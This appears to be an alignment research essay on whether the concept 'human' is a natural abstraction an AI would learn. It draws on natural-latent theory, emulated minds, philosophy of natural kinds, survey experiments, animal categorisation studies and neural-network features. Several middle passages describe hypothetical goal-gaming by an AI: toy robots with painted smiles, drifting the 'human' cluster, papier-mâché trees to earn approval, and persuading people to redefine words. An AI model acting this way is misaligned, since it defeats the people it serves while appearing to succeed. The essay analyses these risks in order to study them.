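Philosophers disagree about how much it matters why a kind's properties occur together. Slater (2014) argues in *Natural Kindness* that a stable cluster of properties can be a natural kind even if no mechanism holds it together. For example, every up quark has the same charge, spin and mass, and this may simply be a fundamental law. If Slater is right, emulated minds might form a kind with humans, or a kind of their own, as long as copying the software reliably kept their mental traits together. Boyd's account makes it harder to put them in the same kind as us, because they wouldn't interbreed with us or develop as we do.

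Humans vary in systematic ways, which is a problem for mediation. Even to someone who knows the speaker is human, a deep voice predicts large hands, because both are more common in adult men. Biologists call stable variation within a species, such as that between males and females or between worker and queen ants, *polymorphism*. Critics of Boyd point out that a species maintains these differences as reliably as it maintains similarities. Boyd suggested that all members share conditional properties, such as having a certain trait if male and at a certain stage of life. *Informationally-Connected Property Clusters, and Polymorphism* rejects this because it is often unclear what it would take for a particular female to have been male. It instead includes all the variants in the cluster, along with the information each provides about the others.

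Natural latents have a simpler remedy, because Wentworth and Lorell allow a latent to be natural given background information, which here would include age and sex. Newborns are a harder case because they have human bodies but can't yet talk or make plans. An observer who saw a newborn only once couldn't tell from its mental traits that it was human, but one who watched it grow up could.

### A world of humans and others

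An invented example shows how well "human" could meet the two conditions, and how it could stop meeting them. Suppose half the beings an AI has to classify are human. Each of ten bodily traits and ten mental traits occurs with probability 0.95 in humans and 0.05 in other beings, and the traits are independent given whether the being is human. The bodily traits together are X1, and the mental traits are X2.

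The label mediates exactly, because we assumed the traits are independent given the label. To check redundancy, suppose an observer looks only at the ten bodily traits. Each trait that is present multiplies the odds that the being is human by 0.95/0.05, or 19, and each missing trait divides them by 19.

If five traits are present and five are missing, they cancel out and leave one full bit of uncertainty. The probability of this is 252 × 0.95⁵ × 0.05⁵, or about 0.000061, so it adds 0.000061 bits to the average. Six-to-four splits in either direction give odds of 19², or 361 to 1, which leaves about 0.027 bits. They have a probability of about 0.00097, so they add another 0.000027 bits. Seven-to-three splits add 0.0000015 bits, and the remaining cases add almost nothing. The total is 0.000089 bits, or roughly 0.0001.

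The mental traits give the same figure by symmetry, so the label is very close to an exact natural latent. Any other model that makes the same predictions and explains the connection between body and mind determines the label to within 0 + 2 × 0.0001 = 0.0002 bits, by the theorem that a mediator determines every redundant latent.

### Adding emulated minds

Now suppose a tenth of all beings are emulated minds. They have each mental trait with probability 0.95, as humans do, and each bodily trait with probability 0.05, as other beings do.

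| Being | Share | Bodily traits | Mental traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 45% | Human | Human |
| Emulated mind | 10% | Not human | Human |
| Other | 45% | Not human | Not human |

"Human" might split into two narrower concepts, and the old label could now refer to either of these *candidate concepts*. "Human body" covers 45% of beings and "human mind" covers 55%.

"Human body" and "human mind" both still mediate perfectly. Every being with a human body is a human, so its bodily and mental traits are independent as before. The beings without human bodies are a mixture, but emulated minds have the same probabilities for bodily traits as the others in that group, so a being's bodily traits don't help predict its mental traits. The same reasoning works for "human mind" with body and mind swapped.

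They fail the redundancy condition. Suppose an observer has worked out from a being's mental traits that it has a human mind. Of every 55 such beings, 45 have human bodies and 10 don't, so the observer's uncertainty about the body is 0.684 bits. In this example, 55% of beings have human minds and the rest never have human bodies, so the average uncertainty is 0.55 × 0.684 = 0.376 bits.

We can check this another way. Someone who knows only the three shares has 1.369 bits of uncertainty about which sort of being they will meet next. Learning whether it has a human mind removes 0.993 bits, the entropy of a 55–45 split, and leaves 0.376. Learning whether it has a human body instead leaves the same amount, so each candidate concept leaves about 0.38 bits of the other unknown. The error from reading the traits themselves is still only about 0.0001 bits.

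Giving every being the same label would restore redundancy, but it would leave the connection between human bodies and human minds unexplained. The two candidate concepts share 0.993 − 0.376 = 0.617 bits of information, so a constant label fails mediation by that amount.

No label does better on redundancy without becoming a constant. If the mental traits alone determine a label, it must be the same for humans and emulated minds, whose mental traits are alike. If the bodily traits alone also determine it, it must be the same for emulated minds and the others, and therefore for everyone.

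Alice and Bob could now use different concepts and still assign the same probability to every combination of bodily and mental traits. Alice sorts beings by body, and her model gives a being without a human body a 2 in 11 chance of having a human mind. Bob sorts them by mind, and his model gives a being with a human mind a 9 in 11 chance of having a human body. If each of them uses "human" for their own concept, they disagree about whether any emulated mind is human. This doesn't contradict Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, because neither concept is a natural latent over X1 and X2.

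A more complete model would probably contain both concepts. Alice's label accounts for the connection between bodily and mental traits, but it doesn't explain why the mental traits of beings without human bodies tend to be all present or all absent. To explain that, she would have to add something like "human mind". Even with both concepts, the two agents could disagree about which one their goals refer to.

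Clustering doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose we score each being 1 or 0 on having a human body and on having a human mind, then run the algorithm with two clusters. If the emulated minds start grouped with the humans, the centre of that cluster is at 0.82 for body and 1 for mind. The emulated minds are 0.82 away from it and 1 away from the centre of the others, so they stay where they are. If they start grouped with the others, they also stay, because they are 0.82 from that cluster's centre and 1 from the humans. Both groupings fit the data equally well. A third grouping, with emulated minds on their own and everyone else together, is also stable but fits much worse. Using three clusters would separate all three sorts of being, but we would still have to decide which of them to call human.

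The general properties of the kind split in a similar way. Wentworth and Lorell describe two pistons full of gas that push against each other. At equilibrium they have the same pressure but may have different temperatures. Pressure is a natural latent across both pistons, while pressure and temperature together form one within each piston. Similarly, facts about human memory or grief might hold for both people and emulated minds, while facts about blood pressure would hold only for people.

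### Rare beings and average errors

The gap between the two concepts shrinks quickly as emulated minds become rarer. If they make up 1% of beings, with humans and others sharing the rest equally, 50.5% of beings have human minds and about 2% of those lack human bodies. The gap is then 0.505 × 0.140, or about 0.07 bits. If emulated minds are one in a million, the gap is about 0.00002 bits, less than a quarter of the uncertainty from reading ten traits, so "human" would look almost as natural as it did before emulated minds existed.

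But Alice and Bob would still disagree about every one of them. In a world with 8 billion humans and 8 billion other beings, one in a million is about 16,000 emulated minds. An observer who learned that one of these had a human mind would be 99.9998% sure that it had a human body, and she would be wrong.

Information theory measures how surprising an event is by the logarithm of its improbability, and by that measure learning the truth about this being would carry about 19 bits of surprise. Multiplying 19 bits by one in a million gives 0.000019 bits, which is nearly the whole gap. So even if a builder showed that an AI's concept of "human" matched ours to within 0.0001 bits, she would know almost nothing about how the AI classifies any sufficiently rare type of being.

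### Learning more about humans, or changing what exists

The example also helps separate ontology refinement from changes in the world. Suppose that half of beings are human again and there are no emulated minds. A microscope now lets the observer check ten more bodily traits in a being's cells, which follow the same probabilities as the first ten. Her uncertainty about the label falls from about 0.00009 bits to less than 0.00000002. The more detailed ontology makes the concept easier to recognise without changing which beings belong to it.

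This needn't happen every time. If cell-level traits had grouped beings differently from faces and speech, learning about cells would have produced new clusters. For humans, the biology behind Boyd's account gives a reason to expect the groupings to match, because the processes that give people human faces also give them human cells. A description in terms of atoms has to fit the same facts, so learning more detail about people need not move the boundary around them. The learner still might not keep the label in a convenient form.

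But more detail about bodies doesn't help once emulated minds are common. The observer could examine every cell and still have 0.376 bits of uncertainty about whether a being has a human mind, because the uncertainty comes from which beings exist.

Wentworth and Lorell use cars to illustrate the distinction. Minivans form one cluster and pickup trucks another. Manufacturers could change these clusters by building enough vehicles that fall elsewhere in the space, but nobody can change them just by deciding to sort the existing vehicles differently.

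In a gas at equilibrium, pressure and temperature are natural latents over distant chunks. If the gas cools into a rigid solid, you can infer the position and orientation of the whole from any small piece, and the solid keeps its shape over time. Wentworth and Lorell treat a change in which variables are natural latents, rather than just in the values of the old ones, as the defining feature of a *phase change*. The arrival of many emulated minds would be this kind of change for "human".

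Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee doesn't cover such a change, because the old and new models would make different predictions. A model learned before emulated minds existed would predict that a being with human mental traits almost certainly has a human body. Data from that earlier world also can't show whether the old concept was "human body" or "human mind", since both applied to the same beings.

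The change could also be fast, because software is easy to copy. If the 16,000 emulated minds in the example doubled 17 times, there would be about 2.1 billion of them, more than a tenth of all beings. Human populations take many generations to grow that much.

### Filling the space between the clusters

So far, the new beings have appeared without explanation. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, argues that a powerful AI could create them while pursuing its goal.

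He starts by playfully asking how somebody with enormous power might break up existing categories. They could separate penguins from birds by creating a large family of "panguens", cold-climate animals that waddle on land and swim well. Most panguens would be mammals, and all could interbreed with penguins. Penguins would then belong more naturally with the panguens than with the birds, although no penguin had changed. They could turn Abraham Lincoln into a bird by filling the gap between humans and birds with hybrids. They could then create hybrids between lizards and every mammal except humans, which would move the other mammals further away from him.

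Suppose an AI is told to make humans happy. Its designers define humans as featherless bipeds with broad, flat nails, and happy humans as those who smile and have high levels of serotonin and certain other chemicals. These definitions work fairly well for the things that exist now, but Armstrong points out that tiny toy robots with painted smiles and some hormones around their processors could also satisfy them. A definition that sorts existing things fairly well may therefore sort possible things very badly, and a more powerful AI can make more of those possible things.

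Using more traits makes such a definition harder to satisfy by accident but doesn't remove the problem. In the original example, with no emulated minds, a being with six of the ten human bodily traits is human with odds of 361 to 1. Only about three in every million non-humans have six or more of the traits. Those odds are correct for beings drawn from the population the model learned about, but not for beings that an optimiser has designed to have the six traits that are easiest to produce. An optimiser might make billions of these.

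A capable AI would probably recognize that its toys weren't people, because it would know how it had made them and see that they lacked most of what humans have in common. Its world model might well put them in a separate cluster. This only helps if the goal refers to the concept in the current world model. If the designers fixed the definition in advance, the AI could understand that the toys weren't people and still get the highest score for making them.

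Tying the goal to a concept that updates has the opposite weakness: the AI could shift the concept by changing the population it learns from, as the imaginary breeder did with penguins. Suppose the AI filled the world with beings slightly easier to satisfy than humans, then with others that were easier still. Each batch could be close enough to the last to join the same cluster, and the centre of "human" would move steadily away from the original people.

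## Is the boundary of “human” set by the world or by our values?

Most people would object to that drift even if the new cluster were natural, because they care about the original people rather than whatever ends up at the centre of a cluster. So they may be using their values, as well as how traits group together, to decide which beings count as human. An AI that learned only to predict the world might then never find their boundary.

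### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky argued for a general version of this worry in 2008, starting with categories that people need for prediction. If purple, egg-shaped, furry objects are nearly always flexible, anyone who wants to predict whether the next one will bend has to group them together, so any good predictor will form roughly the same category.

"Poison" is more complicated, because only their effects on people put hemlock and cyanide in the same category. But we can still test a substance by seeing whether someone who takes it dies, so a predictor that has the category "dead" can work out which substances are poisons.

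But prediction doesn't fix the boundary of "dead". Yudkowsky imagines a poison that destroys one kidney and another that destroys most of the brain, leaving only enough to keep the body breathing in a hospital. We call the brain poison fatal and the kidney poison merely dangerous because we care much more about the brain. He then imagines a woman who still breathes after a poison has turned most of her cerebral cortex to fluid. People could agree on what a brain scan shows and still disagree about whether the poison killed her. No further test would help unless they first agreed on which facts matter.

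Yudkowsky calls a category unnatural if its boundary depends sensitively on people's exact values. He thinks most things people value for their own sake are unnatural categories.

The rest of the argument is about training. Suppose designers show an AI many paperclips, along with near misses such as staples, until it sorts new examples as they would. They then give it the goal of making paperclips. Later the AI considers making paperclips the size of molecules. The designers never thought of this, but if they had, they would have decided, after some agonising, that these weren't real paperclips. The AI can't learn that from its training examples or from any test on the tiny objects.

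The AI could ask the designers, but it would need to know what counts as asking and who counts as a designer. One reader of the essay showed how identifying the right person could fail. He imagined describing himself to an AI by his DNA sequence, rough brain scans and records of his life, and telling it to work out the values of whoever fitted the description. The AI then meets an alien superintelligence that has simulated vast numbers of beings who fit the description but want above all to sort pebbles into correct heaps, so the AI starts sorting pebbles too. An AI told to work out the values of "humanity" could make the same mistake about everyone.

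Another reader explained why this problem affects goals more than predictions. When two people describe the world, a slight difference in how they use a word rarely matters, because both meanings apply to the same existing things. If the world changes, they can invent new categories. A goal also has to cover things that don't exist yet, so its exact boundaries matter from the start.

The training step in Yudkowsky's argument is less convincing for "human" than for paperclips. The AI has to learn the boundary from labelled examples, but if the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, a few examples may be enough, as they are for "dog". His argument is strongest where several concepts fit the examples equally well, as "human body" and "human mind" do.

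### Concepts that depend on the thinker

In his 2024 exchange with Wentworth, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because that concept is useful for pure prediction. He expects a worse match with human concepts about actions and what things can be used for, and the worst match with *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internal workings. His example is "easy to understand". An AI might have nothing corresponding to mental effort, and might instead sort problems by which of its methods work on them. He regards human values as heavily reflective.

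One participant in the discussion doubted that this makes such concepts unlearnable. Someone who met an intelligent alien species could in principle learn what the aliens find easy to understand, or consider ethical, without using introspection. The observer would be learning ordinary facts about the aliens, even though those facts are reflective for the aliens themselves. An AI could study us in the same way, though it couldn't use its own mind as a shortcut, as people do when they imagine themselves in someone else's place.

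"Human" can be any of these sorts of concept, depending on the question. A biologist predicting how long an animal will live, or which diseases it can catch, uses "human" as a purely predictive concept. An AI that must get people's permission before acting needs to know who can give it, which is a question about action. Someone who wonders whether an emulated mind would be "one of us" may be using themselves as the standard and asking whether its experiences would be like theirs. If Yudkowsky is right, an AI's concept will match ours well for the biologist's purposes and worse for the others, but he was stating an expectation and gave no measurements.

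Almost every adult now alive has a human genome, can give permission and has experiences like ours. They count as human by any of these criteria, so nobody needs to consult their values to classify them.

The answers differ for an embryo, a patient with no working cortex or an emulated mind. Two people who disagree about whether an embryo is human, in the sense that matters to them, can agree about its genome, its nervous system and its chances of being born, so more data about embryos won't settle their argument. Yudkowsky warns against pretending that such facts settle the question, whether by insisting that a patient simply is a person because she has human DNA or that she isn't because her cortex is gone.

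### Values are facts about people

If the boundary depends partly on people's values, an AI might still learn it by studying those people. Wentworth and Lorell make this argument about laws in *Natural Latents: The Concepts*. People choose their laws and could choose others, but many citizens, police officers and courts follow the same ones, so an observer can work the laws out from any large group of these people. The laws are therefore redundant across those people, and any natural latent over groups of them has to include the laws. Aliens who built their world models around natural latents would represent our laws too, and could change them only by changing how a great many people behave.

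Wentworth and Lorell check only redundancy here. They set mediation aside because, for something as abstract as a law, it usually holds only given many lower-level facts. They also assume that a natural latent over the people exists.

The same reasoning applies to "human". Registrars record some events as births and others as miscarriages, doctors decide when to switch off life support, and prosecutors bring murder charges for only some killings. An AI that predicts what these people will do has to represent how they classify beings, even if the classification depends entirely on their values.

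A participant in the 2024 discussion suggested that a good predictor would also represent values people haven't reached yet. Knowing the right answer to a maths problem makes it easier to predict students' mistakes, and knowing what people would eventually conclude about their values may make it easier to predict their confused attempts to say what they want. Another participant doubted that people would reach a definite conclusion, because human values may not form a coherent system that extends to very unfamiliar situations.

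Laws are also a favourable example because people mostly agree on what the laws are. But suppose 60% of people would call embryos human and 40% would not. Any large sample of people would reveal that share, just as a long run of flips reveals a coin's bias, so the share could be a natural latent. Knowing the share would let an AI predict opinion polls on the question very well, but the AI still wouldn't know whether a goal of protecting humans covered embryos.

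### What people would call human, and what is human

Even where people agree, a model of how they classify beings isn't enough, because they can be wrong. *Some thoughts on human abstractions*, a post on an alignment forum, uses trees as an example. People have some mental procedure for deciding whether an object is a tree, and a model that predicts human behaviour or writing benefits from representing that procedure, including its mistakes. If a fake tree would fool people, the model should predict that they will call it a tree.

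People are also trying to refer to something beyond their own verdicts, which is whether the object is actually a tree. The post suggests defining this as the answer people would reach if they took a method they endorse for improving their understanding, such as studying biology, to its limit. But the method might never settle on an answer, might settle on a wrong one or might take far too long. Even if the limit exists, it's less useful for predicting what people will do than the everyday procedure is.

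One commenter suggested that feedback from people in real situations would force an AI to learn what trees really are. The post's author replied that this feedback comes from the same fallible procedure. An AI rewarded when people approve of its work could replace a tree with a papier-mâché one, and people would still approve. Telling the AI that you mean the actual thing doesn't help. It may understand the request perfectly but, as with Wentworth's molecule-by-molecule simulation, its model may contain nothing that identifies the actual thing.

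An AI that has to find humans therefore has two possible targets: what people would call human and what is human. A robot that fooled everyone who met it would fit only the first. There is some hope in cases like this, according to the post. If "actually a tree" is a universal enough abstraction, the AI may have it, or something close to it, in its own best model of the world. Training could then find that concept more easily than a model of human judgement. This seems plausible for the robot, because its insides differ from a person's in many ways that matter for prediction. But the post also says that a more capable AI's concepts will probably be further from ours, which would make the match harder to find.

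People can disagree about whether an emulated mind is human without being mistaken about its hardware, memories or behaviour. An AI's best model of the world could contain all those facts and still not settle the question. The answer would then depend on the verdict people would reach after much more thought, and there may be no such verdict.

Defining an AI's target as whatever people would call human has another drawback if the AI is powerful. Wentworth and Lorell's aliens could change our laws only by changing our behaviour, and a powerful AI might be able to do that. If its goal depended on how people use the word "human", it could make the goal easier to achieve by persuading them to use the word differently.

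### Categories that serve many kinds of inquirer

Philosophers have long debated whether classifications depend on the world or on the people who make them. In *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks*, Franklin-Hall (2014) tries to preserve part of each view.

Franklin-Hall starts by observing that scientists' interests influence their categories. Ecologists sort animals into predators and prey, while evolutionary biologists sort the same animals by descent. If early chemists had cared more about reaction speeds, they might have defined elements by atomic weight as well as atomic number. According to her, this is awkward for anyone who thinks the true categories have nothing to do with us, since it would be remarkable luck if our interests had led us to them.

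But she also rejects the idea that a natural kind is whatever suits our purposes. A group made up of three ceiling fans and a geranium wouldn't be a natural kind even if people's only aim were to pick it out. She proposes that natural kinds are the categories that serve both us and most "neighbouring agents", inquirers whose mental abilities and aims in seeking knowledge differ somewhat from ours. Inquirers with many different purposes use the same categories, as liquid from all parts of a bottle passes through its neck.

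Researchers with different interests can arrive at the same concepts for two reasons. First, properties come in clusters, so researchers who study different properties often end up with the same groups. Second, some things help explain many phenomena. Neurons, for instance, play a part in the behaviour of both snails and seals, so researchers with quite different questions need the concept. Neither reason guarantees agreement. Some immune-system traits vary so much within a species that an animal may be more like members of another species in those traits than like its own. Tooth wear can also match more closely across species than within one, because it depends on where an animal lives. A scientist who cared only about those traits would group animals differently.

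"Human" currently does well on this account. A doctor, a linguist and an economist study different properties of people, but all three need categories that cover nearly the same beings. Humans also help explain things as varied as traffic, deforestation and the chemistry of the atmosphere. Only someone with very unusual interests would have no use for the concept.

Classification depends more on the inquirer's aims in disputed cases. An embryologist has good reason to count embryos as human, but an economist has none. If emulated minds existed, an economist would probably group them with people because they could work and trade, while a doctor would not. Franklin-Hall requires only that a category serve most neighbouring inquirers, so whether emulated minds count as human could depend on how many of those inquirers resemble the economist rather than the doctor.

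Her account also deliberately excludes moral aims, since only the aims of inquiry count towards making a kind natural. A boundary that people draw because they care about certain beings could matter a great deal without marking a natural kind in her sense.

In Franklin-Hall's account, whether an AI would share our categories depends largely on whether it counts as a neighbouring inquirer. She measures closeness from our own position and says that we decide how far the neighbourhood extends. Many neighbouring inquirers are our own descendants, whose interests will differ from ours, and she wants today's categories to remain useful to them. An AI that studied the world with roughly human questions might inherit those categories too, but one with very different questions might not, and her account gives no grounds for calling it wrong.

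### Do people share one concept?

So far, "our" boundary has meant one that everyone shares. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, tested how far people share even simple concepts. They recruited 1,799 people online and gave each one a target, either a common animal or an American politician. Participants saw 36 pairs of other animals or politicians and chose which of each pair was more similar to the target, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. They answered every question twice, and each time they guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

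People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they weren't answering at random. The researchers then grouped people with similar answers, using a statistical method that doesn't fix the number of groups in advance. They found 5 to 13 versions of each animal concept and 9 to 19 of each politician concept. The chance that two randomly chosen people shared a version was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians.

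Another experiment asked 1,000 participants yes-or-no questions about features, such as whether a finch is smart. Based on their answers, participants fell into 6 to 11 groups for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Almost everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but participants disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

These results don't show that people draw boundaries in different places. Two people can disagree about whether seals are graceful and still agree about which animals are seals. The experiments also didn't include "human". Marti and colleagues cite earlier work on boundaries, in which people disagreed more about unusual cups and bowls than about typical ones. If "human" is similar, most of the disagreement will be about unusual cases.

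The participants' guesses may matter more to someone building an AI. On most questions, people thought about two-thirds of others would agree with them, even when almost nobody did. A designer who labels difficult cases by her own judgement may therefore not know how unusual that judgement is.

A model that learns from text has a related problem, because it learns a blend of many people's usage. In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, researchers analysed more than 630 billion words and found that writers use words for "person" more like words for men than like words for women. This too is a difference in association and doesn't imply that anyone thinks women aren't people. But an AI that judged unfamiliar beings by their similarity to a typical "person" could carry this bias into its decisions.

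### “True human” as a moral notion

People also seem to use the word "human" in more than one sense. In *'They're Not True Humans'*, Phillips (2022) argues that one sense refers to our species and another to moral character. He compares "human" to "scientist", which can mean someone employed to do research or someone truly committed to following the evidence.

In his first experiment, 413 people read about either a member of our species called Jim or an alien called Xanthon. The character was either kind or a sadistic killer. Participants then rated how natural some sentences about him sounded, from 1 (very weird) to 7 (very natural). One was that he wasn't biologically human but was, in a deeper sense, a true human. Its average rating was 4.71 for the kind alien and 3.43 for the kind Jim. The reverse, that he was biologically human but not a true human, averaged 4.41 for the evil Jim and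 3.28 for the evil alien.

These gaps may arise partly because each sentence began with a claim about biology that was plainly false of the character with the lower rating. Phillips's second experiment avoids this problem because both characters were human. Participants read about either a serial killer who shoots a petrol station attendant because he feels like it, or a teenager who panics during a robbery and shoots the attendant. They rated their agreement with the claim that he wasn't a true human on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 4.57 for the serial killer and 2.84 for the teenager.

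A further experiment with 700 people compared men who lacked different traits. Ratings of the "not a true human" sentence averaged 4.03 for a man with no morals and 3.83 for a man with no emotions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ratings averaged below 3 for men with no intelligence or no capacity for reason. So people treat character, and perhaps emotion, as more central to this sense of "human" than reasoning. But even the highest averages were near the scale's midpoint of 4, which suggests that many participants were lukewarm about the idea or rejected it.

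The psychologist Paul Bloom objected that "true human" might just be a term of praise, in which case any serious criticism of someone would count as denying their humanity. Phillips responded with new experiments in *Normative Dehumanization and the Ordinary Concept of a True Human*. In one, 204 people compared Michael, who never does anything wrong, with William, who tries to be good but sometimes lies or cheats. On a scale from 0 to 100, Michael scored higher as an ideal human (76 to 56), but William scored higher as a true human (84 to 65). If "true human" were only praise, Michael should have scored higher on both.

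This moral sense makes it dangerous to use "what people would call human" as an AI's target. Phillips describes a mob that killed three Roma in a Romanian village in 1993. One of its members first spoke of her victims as people, then said that they were "not really people" and called them criminals. He suggests that she switched between the two senses. The philosopher Killmister, who treats "human" as a socially constructed category, notes that a society could have granted a similar status to only a small part of our species. An AI that learned the word from such a society would predict its members' behaviour well but would not count most of the people living there as human.

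Defining “human” by species would protect the Roma villagers whatever their neighbours said about them. But it would exclude the kind alien, whom many of Phillips's participants were willing to call a true human. On most readings, it would also exclude emulated minds.

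## Do trained learners form a concept of “human”?

A learner that knows nothing about species or moral character may still form a category that covers people. Animals are a good test of this because they can't learn the category from how people use words. Psychologists have trained pigeons and monkeys to find people in photographs since the 1960s. Many of the animals did it well, but it has been much harder to establish what they were responding to.

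### Pigeons

Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland published the first of these experiments in 1964. They rewarded five pigeons with food for pecking a key when a slide contained at least one person. The birds saw about 80 slides per session from a collection of more than 1,200, and roughly half the slides showed people. The people varied in age, sex, race, size and clothing. The pigeons learned quickly and, according to Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), also responded correctly to pictures they had never seen.

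Herrnstein and Loveland suggested that the task was easy because the pigeons already had the concept “people” and only had to apply it to photographs. If so, this would strongly support the natural abstraction hypothesis, since a pigeon's brain is so unlike ours. But Dittrich, Adam and colleagues (2010) treat this difference as a reason for doubt, pointing out that the last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 310 million years ago and that the two visual systems have developed independently since then. We can't assume that a pigeon sees a photograph as we do, so a bird might sort the slides correctly without recognising anybody in them.

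Yamazaki and colleagues (2007) list other cues the birds could use. The birds might look for parts of people, such as heads and legs, with or without checking that the parts are in the right places. They might also use colour or shading, if these happen to differ between pictures with and without people.

Ulrike Aust and Ludwig Huber tried to separate these possibilities by altering the pictures. They trained four pigeons on 80 colour photographs, half of which showed people. Two pigeons got food for pecking at the pictures with people, and the other two for pecking at the pictures without. After 12 sessions, Aust and Huber mixed in new photographs. They scored the birds by the chance that a picture from the rewarded group drew more pecks than one from the unrewarded group, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On new pictures, the birds rewarded for people scored 0.73 and the others 0.75.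 Both scores were clearly better than chance, but lower than the scores of about 0.93 and 0.88 on the familiar pictures.

The two pairs of birds performed differently on new greyscale pictures. The pair rewarded for people did as well as before, scoring 0.75. The other pair scored only 0.57, which could easily have been luck, so colour seems to have mattered to them.

Aust and Huber then cut pictures into small squares and shuffled them. They cut some of the familiar photographs into 256 squares. Each square covered 64 pixels, about a ninth of the area taken up by the eyes, nose and mouth of an average face in these pictures. No person was recognisable any more, but the pigeons could still mostly tell which pictures had contained people. The pigeons did much worse on shuffled versions of photographs they had never seen.

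This suggests that the pigeons had memorised tiny details of the training pictures, such as a patch of a particular colour, and looked for those. It also counts against the idea that they relied on overall brightness or the mix of colours. Shuffling changes neither, so they should have coped with new shuffled pictures as well as with familiar ones. Skin colour can't have been enough either, because the new shuffled pictures still contained skin-coloured squares.

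Memory wasn't the whole explanation. In a further experiment, Aust and Huber cut people out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from pictures without people. In the most telling version, the person was new to the birds and the background was one they had learned to associate with the absence of people. A bird that had memorised backgrounds should have treated this as a picture without people. The two birds rewarded for pecking at pictures of people pecked at it about as much as at any other picture of a person, so they seem to have learned to look for a human figure.

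The other two birds pecked at these pictures at a rate between their usual rates for the two groups of pictures, perhaps because both the person and the background influenced them. All four pigeons had trained on the same photographs, divided into the same two groups, and their training differed only in which group brought food. Aust and Huber think that a distinguishing object may be easier to learn about when it appears in the rewarded pictures. With only two birds trained each way, the difference could have other causes, but it fits the view that the same data isn't enough to ensure that learners form the same concept.

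The result also depends on the experiment. In 1983, Greene trained pigeons to find one particular person, then added that person to pictures that had previously gone unrewarded. The pigeons still treated those pictures as unrewarded, so the background had mattered more to them than the person.

Pigeons can therefore learn something fairly close to “contains a human figure”, but they often learn other things as well or instead. Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) think pigeons characteristically reduce complicated pictures to a few visual features or dimensions. In their experiment, the birds sorted each figure by the direction of its long axis.

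### Monkeys

Monkeys' visual systems are much closer to ours, so their categories might be closer too. *Contextual Congruency Effect in Natural Scene Categorization* describes a 1984 experiment in which Schrier and colleagues taught macaques three categories: humans, monkeys and the letter A. The macaques could apply all three to new pictures. Picking out the letter A doesn't require knowing anything about writing, and the macaques may not have needed an abstract idea of humans or monkeys either, because members of each category look alike.

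D'Amato and Van Sant (1988), in *The Person Concept in Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, trained seven capuchin monkeys to tell slides that showed people from slides that didn't. The monkeys needed 20 to 100 examples before they could sort new slides correctly on first sight. Three of them then saw a different collection of slides and sorted those well too.

By the usual standards this is good evidence of a concept, but later researchers cite the experiment as a case in which the animals chose by a single feature, the colour red. Presumably red was more common in the pictures with people, perhaps because of their clothes.

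A monkey could pass such tests by looking for red. Suppose half the slides show people, and red appears in 70% of these but only 20% of the others. A monkey that chose every slide with red in it would be right about 70% of the slides with people and 80% of those without, or 75% overall. It would do just as well on new slides, because it never relied on having seen the old ones, and on a second collection if the photographers had taken similar pictures of similarly dressed people. But it would be wrong about every slide that showed a person and no red, or red and no person.

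Testing a learner on new pictures can therefore show that it hasn't merely memorised the old ones. To find out which concept it has learned, an experimenter needs pictures that fit one possible concept but not another. A few may turn up by chance, so a learner's mistakes are worth studying. Aust and Huber created such pictures deliberately, using pasted figures.

One objection is that simple cues work only because the tasks are so simple. With just two categories, such as faces and houses, an animal may need only to check for round eyes or square windows. *Perceptual category learning of photographic and painterly stimuli* gave macaques a much harder task. They saw four pictures at once, each from a different category, and had to give a separate response to each. The categories consisted of photographs in one phase and works by famous painters in another. The macaques found the paintings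 harder, as people did, but they learned both. The paper argues that no short list of details would have been enough, and that the animals must have perceived each picture as a whole.

That may well be right, and it would mean that at least some animals can learn more than a single cue like red. But animals that perceive whole pictures could still draw the boundary of “human” in many different places. A still photograph mainly shows what somebody looks like. A monkey that recognised people perfectly in photographs might have a concept of the human body, but we couldn't tell from the experiment whether it connected that body with speech, plans or anything else about people.

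### Units and features in neural networks

Researchers can examine the inside of an artificial network much more easily than a pigeon's brain. In 2012, a team at Google trained a large network on unlabeled still frames from YouTube videos and found units that responded mainly to faces or to human bodies. Other researchers later trained a network only to name the kind of scene in a photograph, such as a bedroom, and found that it had developed units for objects in those scenes. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI examined CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions. Some of its units responded to one particular person, whether the input was a photograph, a drawing or the person's written name.

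These findings support the idea that faces, bodies and individual people are worth representing, since the designers hadn't asked for such units. But a unit for faces is not a unit for humans, because it might respond to a doll and not to a person facing away. A network could have separate units for faces, bodies, voices and names without having one that covered exactly the beings we call human.

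Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for cleaner features in current vision-language models, which handle both pictures and text. According to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), this can produce more than 100,000 features, too many to label by hand. Instead, researchers usually collect pictures or texts that activate a feature and ask a language model what they have in common.

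This is a sensible way to get a rough label, but it has the same weakness as the early animal experiments. Suppose a feature responds to anything with a clothed human shape, and 1% of the pictures that activate it show shop mannequins. If the language model is given 20 of these pictures at random, there is about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that none shows a mannequin, and the model would then probably label the feature “person”. The language model also gets only pictures that activate the feature, so it gets no examples of people the feature misses. A feature that responded only to adults standing upright could easily get the same label.

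Aust and Huber's methods would work here too. A researcher could paste a person onto an empty street and check whether the feature activates, then replace the person with a mannequin, a statue or a chimpanzee in the same pose. Researchers can also make a heat map showing which parts of a picture most affect the network's answer. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, found a mistake this way. His students had photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time, and bubbles in the alcohol formed different patterns on different days. The network classified the insects surprisingly well, but a heat map showed that its answers depended on the bubbles, not the insects.

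Another of Aust and Huber's procedures would test whether a network treats different body parts as belonging to the same kind of being. They devised it to find out whether pigeons understand that pictures show real things. The experimenter takes pigeons that are familiar with people, trains them on pictures of incomplete human figures, then shows them the missing parts. A bird that had recognised the figures as people could draw on its experience of whole people to respond to those parts, while one that had learned only the patterns in the training pictures would have no reason to respond.

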